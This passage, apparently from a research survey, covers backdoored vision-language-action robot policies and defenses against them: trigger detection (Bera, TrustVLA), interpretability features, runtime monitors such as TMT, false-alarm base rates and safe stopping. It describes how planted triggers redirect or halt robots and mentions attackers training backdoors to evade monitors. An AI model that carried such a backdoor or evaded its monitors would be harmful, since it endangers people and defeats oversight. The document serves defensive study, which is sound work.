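Preventing the unsafe movement is easier than restoring the proper one. With Bera running, DexGraspVLA completed its proper task in 74.2% of triggered trials, and roughly one triggered trial in six ended in a failure other than the unsafe movement.

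Bera depends more on the trigger looking unusual than on the attention shift. The researchers replaced each part in turn and averaged clean success and resistance to the attack. The full method scored 87.5 out of 100, compared with 78.8 without the attention filter and 57.5 with randomly chosen tokens instead of outliers.

Bera is weaker against everyday objects. It did worse against a red bottle cap, which suited the scene, than against the checkerboard or a round block. It might also erase a harmless object that is new to the scene and attracts attention, but the paper reports no test of this. The researchers poisoned 30% of the demonstrations, three times the share in GoBA's main experiments, which may have made the trigger's internal effects unusually strong.

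### When uncertainty becomes uniform

Fu and colleagues' defense, TrustVLA, measures how certain the network seems to be at each point in the image. A language model's last step, the output head, converts a token's final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Fu and colleagues apply this step to every token after every layer. They add up the exponentials of the scores to get the total evidence $E$, and define uncertainty as

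$$u=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With no evidence, $u$ is 0.5, and it approaches zero as the evidence grows. The output head has no training on vectors from the middle of the network, so these values are not real probabilities. Fu and colleagues use them only to detect departures from normal.

In a clean scene, uncertainty varies from patch to patch. With the trigger in view, it became nearly uniform across the image in the late layers for both BadVLA and INFUSE, but varied more than usual in the first layer.

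Fu and colleagues suggest that the trigger adds the same signal to many patches at once, which multiplies their evidence by a common factor. For example, two patches with evidence of $V$ and $4V$ have uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.17. If the trigger multiplies the evidence by 20, the uncertainties fall to 0.05 and 0.01, which are much closer together. However, the gap narrows only if the evidence is already fairly large. For patches that start with $0.05V$ and $0.2V$, the same factor would move the uncertainties apart, from 0.49 and 0.45 to 0.33 and 0.17. Fu and colleagues also assume the shared signal rather than demonstrate it.

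To decide whether an image is suspicious, TrustVLA adds up three components:

$$R=r_{\text{collapse}}+r_{\text{evidence}}+r_{\text{early}}$$

The first measurement is high when the average and minimum uncertainty are low, the second when evidence is strong overall and in the late layers, and the third when uncertainty varies a lot between patches in the first layer. TrustVLA scales each measurement by its normal range in clean rollouts and sets the alarm threshold slightly above nearly all clean scores. It needs no example of the trigger. None of these measurements directly captures the uniformity in the late layers, so the detector's success supports that finding only indirectly.

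### Covering the trigger

After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for a small region that accounts for the high score. It starts with the eight patches whose share of attention rises most in the late layers compared with all layers. From these it forms candidate regions of up to 16 patches, about 6% of the image. It covers each region $S$ in turn, runs the network again and checks whether the score returns to normal:

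$$R\big(M_S(X)\big)\le\tau$$

Here $X$ is the image, $M_S$ covers the region and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. Among the regions that pass, TrustVLA picks a small one that lowers the score a lot. It inpaints that region, filling it in to match its surroundings, and gives the resulting image to the policy. If no region passes, the robot is supposed to stop.

In simulation, TrustVLA raised an alarm in 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts under the BadVLA attack and in all 2,000 under INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack. The table shows how well the robot performed with TrustVLA running. Without a defense, the robot failed every triggered rollout. The last column gives the share of trigger-free success still lost to the trigger.

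| Attack | Suite | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| BadVLA | Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 8.5% |
| BadVLA | Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 9.4% |
| BadVLA | Long | 92.8% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| INFUSE | Spatial | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| INFUSE | Object | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| INFUSE | Goal | 95.0% | 93.4% | 1.7% |
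| INFUSE | Long | 92.4% | 86.6% | 6.3% |

The remaining effect averages 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE, compared with 99.9% and 60.1% after weight auditing.

There were no false alarms in the clean test rollouts, but these used the same benchmark scenes as the rollouts that set the threshold. The result may not hold in a real kitchen, where people often bring in new objects. The closest test to this added a plain white or gray patch to the image in 40 rollouts of a single task, and neither patch caused an alarm. In a separate test on recorded measurements, the false alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean examples and 2.5% with 40. A standard outlier detector also caught every triggered example in that test, with a false alarm rate of 3.0% at 40 examples. So with enough clean data, it may be possible to detect triggers without a theory of how backdoors work.

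Attention alone was a poor guide to the trigger's location. In another experiment with BadVLA, covering the region identified from attention alone restored 74.0% of triggered rollouts, compared with 88.4% for the full method.

Fu and colleagues also tested a physical trigger, a purple wooden block, with a backdoored $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm with two cameras. Each result is out of 30 rollouts:

| Policy and scene | Strawberries into a bowl | Placing and stacking blocks |
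|---|---|---|
| Clean policy, no trigger | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored policy, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger, TrustVLA | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA brought the robot's performance close to its level without the trigger, but on the strawberries that level was already far below the clean policy's. The 15 successes in 30 rollouts are compatible with a true success rate of about 31% to 69%. Fu and colleagues report no real-robot trials of a clean policy with the purple block in view, or of TrustVLA without the block, so the false alarm rate on the real arm is unknown. They also did not test a targeted attack such as GoBA, which *TMT* includes in its study of runtime detection.

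### Where the repair fails

Most failures in simulation came from covering the wrong region or too little of the right one. When the researchers gave the software the trigger's exact location, the robot completed 96.1% of triggered rollouts with BadVLA, compared with 90.2% when TrustVLA had to find the trigger. In a smaller test on the long tasks, with five rollouts per task, all the triggered failures occurred in two tasks, arranging a mug and a pudding around a plate and putting a book into a compartment of a desk caddy. Both require the robot to see several objects close together, so painting over part of the scene can easily remove something it needs.

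A larger trigger could also cause problems. The 16-patch limit is about 6% of the image, so an object close to a wrist camera might exceed it.

TrustVLA can't repair the image when the trigger is part of the task. If an upside-down cup is the trigger and the robot has to pick up that cup, painting over it removes both the trigger and the target. TrustVLA also can't repair the image when the trigger is spread over all of it, as with a color filter. In these cases, Fu and colleagues expect TrustVLA to raise an alarm and stop the robot, but they report no experiments with such triggers. Stopping is safer than a wrong movement, but an attacker who only wants to halt a production line would still succeed.

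An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could also train the backdoor to keep the internal measurements normal. Fu and colleagues tried this in two settings, with 50 triggered rollouts in each, and TrustVLA still detected every triggered rollout. The test was small, covered only one evasion method on one suite, and was run by researchers who had no incentive to make the evasion succeed.

### What "causal" means here

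Fu and colleagues call the region that TrustVLA covers a "compact causal footprint", meaning that covering it returns the monitor's score to normal. They state that they are not making a claim about the underlying causal structure. The test shows that the region causes the alarm, but not how the policy turns the trigger into a wrong movement.

The recovered rollouts add evidence that the covered pixels affect the robot's behavior, which researchers who plant a trigger already know. They don't show whether the uniform uncertainty causes the failure or merely accompanies it. To find out, researchers would have to restore the normal pattern inside the network while leaving the trigger in view, and see whether the robot recovered. They could also impose the uniform pattern in a clean scene and see whether the robot failed. TrustVLA includes neither experiment, but researchers have made similar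 internal changes to policies without backdoors.

### Features that people can read and change

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Lee, Park and colleagues also used to reduce state hallucination. In an internal vector $h$, feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and an activity $z_i$. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the robot runs, which they call steering:

$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

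Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 amplify it. If these changes affect the robot's behavior as we would expect from the feature's meaning, and random changes of the same size do not, the policy probably uses that feature.

The first successful steering of VLA models did not use sparse autoencoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) found directions in $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA related to the speed and direction of movement, and used them to change the robot's behavior in simulation and on a real arm. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) used linear functions to read and control features related to the robot's actions.

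Steering can also redirect a robot to another object, much as GoBA does. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature has several dimensions. The researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then changed two or three features at the word naming that object. The robot went for another object that they had chosen in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56, compared with 45 when they used an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A backdoor might redirect the arm through the same features, but nobody appears to have tested this.

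In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced much larger parts of the computation. They recorded the internal vectors of $\pi_{0.5}$ during one task and inserted them into its action expert during another. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated rollouts, although the camera showed a different scene. The researchers also tested a real arm after moving the recorded task's object 10–15 cm, and it went to the old position in all 50 trials. The inserted vectors seem to encode a path to a location rather than the identity of the object to fetch.

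The same method could show where a backdoor takes effect. A researcher could record the vectors from a triggered rollout, insert them into a clean one layer by layer, and see at which layer the attacker's behavior appears. The researcher would need to know the trigger, and no published study seems to have tried this on a backdoored robot policy.

Individual features are harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that several features carry the same information. If a trigger is also spread over several features, removing one may leave the backdoor working.

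The autoencoder can also damage the policy it is used to explain. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed only one layer's vectors, replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction. With OpenVLA, average success on LIBERO fell from 68.0% to at most 0.2% in three of the four layers they tested, and to 34.8% in the last. The reconstructions captured at least 91% of the variation in the vectors, but the missing part was evidently important for movement. With $\pi_{0.5}$, success stayed above 95%. The steering formula above avoids most of this damage by adding only the change in one feature to the original vector.

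### Naming the features behind a failure

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a monitor called MIND that describes failures in terms of named features. They begin with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is nearly always true when the feature is active. If $F$ is the set of moments when the feature is active and $X_c$ the set when concept $c$ is true, this share is

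$$P=\frac{|F\cap X_c|}{|F|}$$

It must be at least 0.9 on recordings that were not used to choose the name. The feature must also be active in a minimum share of the moments when the concept is true.

The monitor tracks how often each named feature has been active and computes a failure score as a weighted sum of these histories, so the score splits exactly into a contribution from each feature. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If the "gripper closing next" feature was active while "gripper near bowl" was not, MIND attributes the failure to closing too early rather than to an error in locating the bowl.

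In simulation, the named features detected failures of $\pi_{0.5}$ about as well as the full internal vectors did. The named features caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts, while the full vectors caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. Explaining failures was harder. MIND's written diagnosis gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and for 3 of 8 failures on a real arm that had to put a pot and its lid on a stove.

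Steering confirmed most of the feature names for OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, amplifying the feature made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm moved along the expected axis but in the opposite direction. A feature's name therefore describes when the feature is active and may not match its effect.

Ahmed and colleagues' main experiments include no planted trigger, and the concept list has no entry for an unexpected object such as a box with a toxic-warning label. If such a box made the robot abandon the soup, MIND might correctly report that the policy never represented the soup as grasped, but it would not identify the box as the cause.

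### Has anyone found a planted trigger this way?

No published study appears to have found a planted trigger as a readable feature in a robot policy without knowing the trigger in advance. The closest evidence comes from language models, and there too the researchers knew the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a trigger planted in one of the Gaperon models to make it switch languages. Single features almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from similar prompts without it. Changing many of these features had no useful effect, so they indicated the trigger's presence but did not control the response. Removing features at one particular point in the network suppressed the switch, and activating them in clean prompts produced it, mainly for French. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders, to compare attacks that mislabel poisoned examples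 with attacks that leave the labels correct.

A more basic problem is that users who don't know the trigger may not record any examples of it. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from recorded vectors, so without those examples it is unlikely to learn a feature for the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, the features detected the trigger especially well when the autoencoder's training data contained extra examples of it. Users who have the original poisoned dataset could train the autoencoder on that.

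Even with the right recordings, the trigger's feature might be hard to notice, because it would be active in only a few demonstrations, as many harmless features are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) sorted features into general ones and memorized ones, which are active only in particular episodes or scenes. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary, at most one feature in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Swann and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a small dataset, which many users do, increases memorization. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses four of Swann and colleagues' measures of feature activity to classify features automatically.

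Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low count of general features comes from averaging all the tokens of an image before training the autoencoder. They trained on each token separately and found many features that kept their meaning in new recordings. If they are right, fewer harmless features would resemble a trigger, but a user would still have to examine the ones that do. Jin and colleagues' method would not help much with that examination, since it looks for features that change at key points in the gripper's path. They acknowledge that it can miss a switch to another object if the path stays the same.

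A known behavior is easier to trace. The researchers who redirected a robot with multidimensional features also found a feature in $\pi_{0.5}$ that became active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. They used it to find similar moments in the DROID dataset, then fine-tuned the model again without training on those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. When someone closed the gripper before a grasp, the new policy averaged 12.9 seconds to reopen it, versus 3.1 seconds for the unmodified policy. (The paper's text gives 14.25 and 1.89 seconds for these averages.) The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary trials. The same procedure might find poisoned demonstrations after an incident, but the researchers began with recordings of the behavior they wanted to remove.

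Bera and TrustVLA come closer to finding an unknown trigger, although they locate it in the image rather than among the network's features. If the robot recovers when the software covers part of the image, the user can look at what that part showed. The user could then put the object back on the table, confirm that it sets off the behavior, and train the policy to ignore it.

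## Can a monitor catch the trigger while the robot runs?

A monitor can catch some triggers soon after they appear, but the best one tested so far still misses many triggered rollouts and raises too many false alarms. Performance depends heavily on the attack. A monitor that detects every rollout in which the robot breaks down may still miss most of those in which it competently carries away the wrong object.

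*TMT*, which introduces a detector of the same name, defines the task. The user has rollouts recorded with no trigger in view and can read the policy's internal vectors while the robot runs, but doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the policy. The monitor must learn normal operation from these trusted rollouts, then raise an alarm soon after a trigger appears, without mistaking a new task for an attack. The rollouts must be free of triggers, because a monitor fitted to recordings with the toxic-label box on the table would treat the box as normal.

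### Two models of normal operation

TMT adds two small networks to the policy and leaves the policy's own weights alone. The token model learns what the vectors entering the policy's main stack of layers usually look like. Its training resembles that of a flow-matching policy. The developers mix a normal sequence of tokens $X$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, and the network $f$ learns to predict $\epsilon-X$. When the input contains no noise, it holds no information about $\epsilon$, which averages zero, so the best prediction is simply $-X$. The score measures how far the network is from that prediction:

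$$s_{\text{token}}=\frac{\lVert X+f(X,0;c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of each vector, and $c$ is the average token from the policy's previous query, which gives the network context. The score should be close to zero for familiar tokens and higher for unfamiliar ones.

The layer model predicts how each layer changes the vectors. If $H_\ell$ holds the vectors at depth $\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ is the typical size of the change there, the quantity to predict is $\Delta_\ell=(H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell)/\sigma_\ell$. The score is the average error over the $K$ tokens with the worst predictions, at one chosen layer $\ell^*$:

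$$s_{\text{layer}}=\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{i\in\text{worst }K}\big\lVert\big[g(H_{\ell^*},\ell^*)-\Delta_{\ell^*}\big]_i\big\rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the layer model's prediction. This can reveal a trigger whose tokens look ordinary at first but change how the later layers process them.

TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The developers set both thresholds from the highest scores in trusted rollouts held out from training. The token model's threshold is the 99th percentile of those scores plus a margin.

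TMT chooses the layer $\ell^*$ only after the token model flags a rollout of a familiar task. It then compares the layer model's errors at each layer in that rollout with the normal errors for that layer. If these errors are also abnormal, TMT picks the layer whose errors exceed normal by the most and monitors it from then on, in both familiar and new tasks. No person has to confirm that an attack took place.

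### Eleven monitors on unfamiliar tasks

The main experiment compared TMT with ten other detectors on OpenVLA-OFT policies with backdoors from BadVLA, GoBA or DropVLA. The researchers fitted every detector on rollouts of three of LIBERO's ten long tasks and tested it on the other seven.

Some of the competing methods are backdoor detectors. STRIP alters an input in several ways and checks how much the predictions vary, because a backdoored classifier tends to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present, even if the rest of the image changes. TrustVLA measures uncertainty across the image.

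Other detectors look for anything unusual. Random network distillation (RND) uses one network with fixed random weights and trains another to copy its outputs on normal data. The copy is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so the gap between the two networks' outputs measures novelty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies RND to the policy's image features in a detector called FIPER. Novelty alone would trigger an alarm in any new situation, including those the policy can handle, so FIPER also requires high uncertainty in the policy's actions. It measures this by sampling a batch of possible movements and calculating how widely they are spread.

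The table shows the share of triggered rollouts each monitor caught, followed by the share of benign rollouts with at least one false alarm. ReDiffuser is another detector based on RND.

| Monitor | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| RND (robot state only) | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |
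| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER (novelty part only) | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |

With GoBA, TrustVLA raised alarms on more benign rollouts than triggered ones. It had raised no false alarms in Fu and colleagues' own tests, but those used the same kind of scenes as its calibration. Unfamiliar tasks are only part of the problem, because even when the *TMT* researchers gave it benign rollouts from every task, TrustVLA caught only 18.6% of GoBA rollouts and raised false alarms on 22.2% of benign ones. The pattern of uncertainty that reveals BadVLA seems to be missing in GoBA.

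STRIP's problem was mostly its threshold. It scored a randomly chosen triggered GoBA rollout above a randomly chosen benign one 94% of the time, but a threshold that suited the three familiar tasks was too high for the new ones. With benign rollouts from all ten tasks, STRIP caught 80.4% of GoBA rollouts with 3.0% false alarms. Several general detectors also improved, and RND's detection rate rose from 0.6% to 85.8%. TMT caught 95.4% with 0.6% false alarms. Detection is therefore much easier for a user who can record every task in advance.

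TMT's lead also depends on the policy. On $\pi_{0.5}$, TMT caught 87.7% of GoBA rollouts in new tasks with no false alarms. FIPER's novelty part caught 86.7% but raised false alarms on 8.0% of benign rollouts.

### Competent movement toward the wrong goal

BadVLA is easy to detect because it disrupts the policy's features and makes the arm drift. Under GoBA, each movement could belong to a normal task, and only the choice of object is wrong.

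*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides ordinary failures into erratic behavior and confident mistakes, such as putting an object in the wrong place. A policy that plans several movements ahead makes overlapping predictions, so software can compare them to check whether the plan keeps changing. This catches erratic behavior quickly but misses confident mistakes. To catch those, the paper uses a vision-language model to judge whether the video so far shows progress on the task. Together, the two methods caught over 97% of failures in the paper's tests. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which the paper considers acceptable because a robot making a confident mistake seldom needs to be stopped at once, but that reasoning doesn't hold if the robot is misplacing a knife.

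FIPER's uncertainty test would probably miss the trigger too. A strong backdoor makes the policy consistently try to fetch the box, so its sampled movements are similar and show little uncertainty. The *TMT* comparison did not include this test, so it provides no evidence either way.

A monitor could also check whether the policy attends to the right objects. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracks how much of the policy's attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, on the strongest competing object, on the remaining objects and on the gripper. It compares this record with one from a successful rollout, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot after a sustained deviation. Across four policies following reworded instructions, it stopped 87–100% of failed rollouts and 3–5% of successful ones. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second rollout.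 A box that drew attention away from the soup should show up in such a record, but nobody appears to have tried this monitor on a backdoored policy.

An alarm of this kind doesn't show that a policy has a backdoor. Darwish and colleagues also gave the four untampered policies 24 new instructions that were feasible in the scene, and none completed any of them. In 17 of the 24 cases, OpenVLA carried out a task from its training instead. Similarly, when the policies tested in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) were told to fetch a different object in view, they mostly went for the object usually paired with that scene.

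TMT probably detects GoBA without recognizing the wrong goal. On average, its alarm came 0.28 policy queries after the trigger appeared, before the arm could have moved far toward the box, so it must be responding to the camera image or to how the network processes it. Such an early alarm is good for safety, but a harmless new object might also set it off, and *TMT* reports no test of this. Running the monitor with other boxes on the table, and on a clean policy with the toxic-label box in view, would show whether it detects the backdoor or just unfamiliar objects.

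With DropVLA, TMT raised the alarm an average of 5.68 queries after the trigger in the rollouts it caught. That is about 4.5 seconds if each query covers eight movements, or 0.8 seconds, as in Darwish and colleagues' setup for the same model. The gripper opens almost at once, so an alarm that late can't prevent the drop, though it can stop the robot from doing further damage.

### One test on a real arm

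*TMT* also put GoBA's backdoor into $\pi_{0.5}$ on a WidowX arm with four pick-and-place tasks. It fitted the monitors on two tasks and tested them on the other two.

| Monitor | Triggered rollouts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% | 0% |
| RND (robot state only) | 100% | 0% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% | 16.7% |
| FIPER (novelty part only) | 100% | 26.7% |
| TrustVLA | 0% | 8.3% |

They left out STRIP because it has to run the policy several times per image, which took too long for the robot.

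RND did as well as TMT here without using the camera image or the policy's internal vectors, so the robot's own state was evidently enough to tell the attacker's behavior from the user's tasks. In simulation, RND caught none of the triggered rollouts on $\pi_{0.5}$. The real tasks may have been more alike than the simulated ones, which would make any departure from them easier to detect. This test shows that TMT can run on a real robot, but not that the robot needs such an elaborate monitor. There were no false alarms in 60 benign rollouts, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%.

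### How much depends on the incident

*TMT* describes its comparison as post hoc. It doesn't say which design choices the researchers had fixed before they saw the test results, so the figures may overstate the method's performance. The researchers also adapted the competing detectors themselves.

The choice of layer matters more. On unfamiliar tasks, the token model alone caught 0.6% of GoBA rollouts and 15.2% of DropVLA rollouts. The layer model caught 83.4% and 73.6%, the same as the full detector. But TMT can't choose which layer to monitor until the token model has flagged a triggered rollout of a familiar task. If the trigger first appears during a new task, TMT would presumably depend on the token model alone and would almost certainly miss GoBA.

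The software could also choose the wrong layer to monitor. If a false alarm passed its checks, it would choose a layer that had nothing to do with the backdoor. A layer chosen after one attack might not work for another backdoor in the same policy. A user can reduce the first risk by having someone review the flagged rollout before the software chooses.

Monitors are largely untested against attackers who know which monitor they face. *TMT* reports no experiment with such an attacker, and the evasion test on TrustVLA was small. High detection rates against attacks that predate a monitor are weak evidence that it would catch attacks designed to evade it.

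### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose that one rollout in 10,000 contains a trigger and that TMT performs as it did against GoBA. Over 10,000 rollouts, we would expect 0.83 real alarms and about 857 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.0001\times 0.834}{0.0001\times 0.834+0.9999\times 0.0857}\approx 0.1\%$$

If each rollout takes a minute, someone would have to handle about five alarms an hour for a week, and probably one alarm in that whole week would be real.

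Axelsson (2000) argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, for software that watches for computer break-ins, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate because harmless events are so much more common. In an example with a million log entries and two break-ins a day, a third of alarms would be false even with a perfect detection rate and only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless entries. Axelsson also cites research on plant control rooms which suggests that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

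To reach even that level in the robot example, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one in 12,000 benign rollouts. The tests described here are too small to verify such a rate. The 0% false-alarm rate in DropVLA appears to come from 250 benign rollouts, which is compatible with a true rate of 1.2%, or 120 false alarms in 10,000 rollouts. Confirming a rate of one in 12,000 with 95% confidence would take about 36,000 benign rollouts with no alarms.

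The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and triggers may come in clusters. If someone leaves the box on the table, it triggers every rollout until it is removed, so a run of alarms would be stronger evidence of a trigger than a single alarm. But false alarms can cluster too, because a new tablecloth that sets off the monitor once may keep setting it off all day.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

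Cutting the power is often a bad response. The survey *Physical AI* points out that doing so can release a load, and that a legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over. An arm holding a knife or a full pan should usually keep holding it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, found that policies trained to avoid a task often can't stop once it is underway. In simulation, they let the original OpenVLA-OFT policy begin a forbidden task, then switched control to a policy trained not to do it. One such policy had learned to return the arm to its home position. It never turned on a stove when it was in control from the start, but it did in 97.5% of early takeovers and 100% of mid-task ones. When it took over halfway through placing a bottle, 65% of rollouts ended in a drop or a similar incident.

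The paper's own method, SAFI, uses demonstrations of the forbidden task but replaces the recorded actions with keeping the arm still and leaving the gripper as it is. The policy learns this alongside the original actions of the permitted tasks. After takeover, the SAFI-trained policy completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of rollouts, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and had no recorded drops or falls.

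Liu and colleagues also tested SAFI on GoBA, with takeovers at about the time the gripper reached the toxic-label box. The backdoored policy put the box where the attacker wanted it in 87.5% of rollouts. The retrained policy never did, and its success rate on clean tasks was 96.0%. However, this training used the poisoned demonstrations, and a user who has identified those no longer needs a monitor to discover the trigger. The retrained robot is also supposed to hold still when it sees the box, so anyone with such a box could halt its work. Self-distillation avoids that problem by teaching the robot to carry on with its proper task.

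A monitor may not need a specially trained policy. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used a fixed script that commands no arm movement and leaves the gripper closed. On average, held objects moved 0.6 to 2.4 cm under the script and 1.5 to 4.8 cm under SAFI. After raising an alarm, a monitor could run such a script in place of the policy, whatever the trigger. But the tests included only tasks in which the script had already proved safe, and an unstable object or a half-finished insertion might need a controlled movement instead. SAFI's grip could also weaken with time. In one bowl task, the share of rollouts with the gripper still touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5% when the researchers doubled the waiting time.

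Many safety designs stop the robot and then try to recover. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a sequence in which the robot brakes, backs up to an earlier state, plans again and finally calls a human operator. Backing up and replanning are risky with a backdoored policy, because it would probably do the same thing again while the trigger was still in view. It would be safer to call the operator right after braking. The paper also recommends reporting how often a robot uses each step, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use.

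After a monitor stops the robot, the robot shouldn't restart by itself. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a stopped humanoid stands balanced until an operator has cleared the cause of the stop and confirmed it by hand. If the suspected cause is a trigger, the operator would have to find the object to clear it.

Searching for a trigger object can be simpler in a factory because the workspace hardly changes. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare the current camera image with a normal one and look for foreign objects or wrongly turned parts. If it finds any, the robot stops and resumes after the object is gone. This check doesn't need access to the policy's internal vectors, but it would be of little use in a kitchen, where new objects arrive every day. The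 paper doesn't treat foreign objects as a critical problem, because they generally don't disrupt the robot's work. If the policy came from an untrusted source, though, the removed object is worth keeping, since it may be the trigger that testers could not have guessed.
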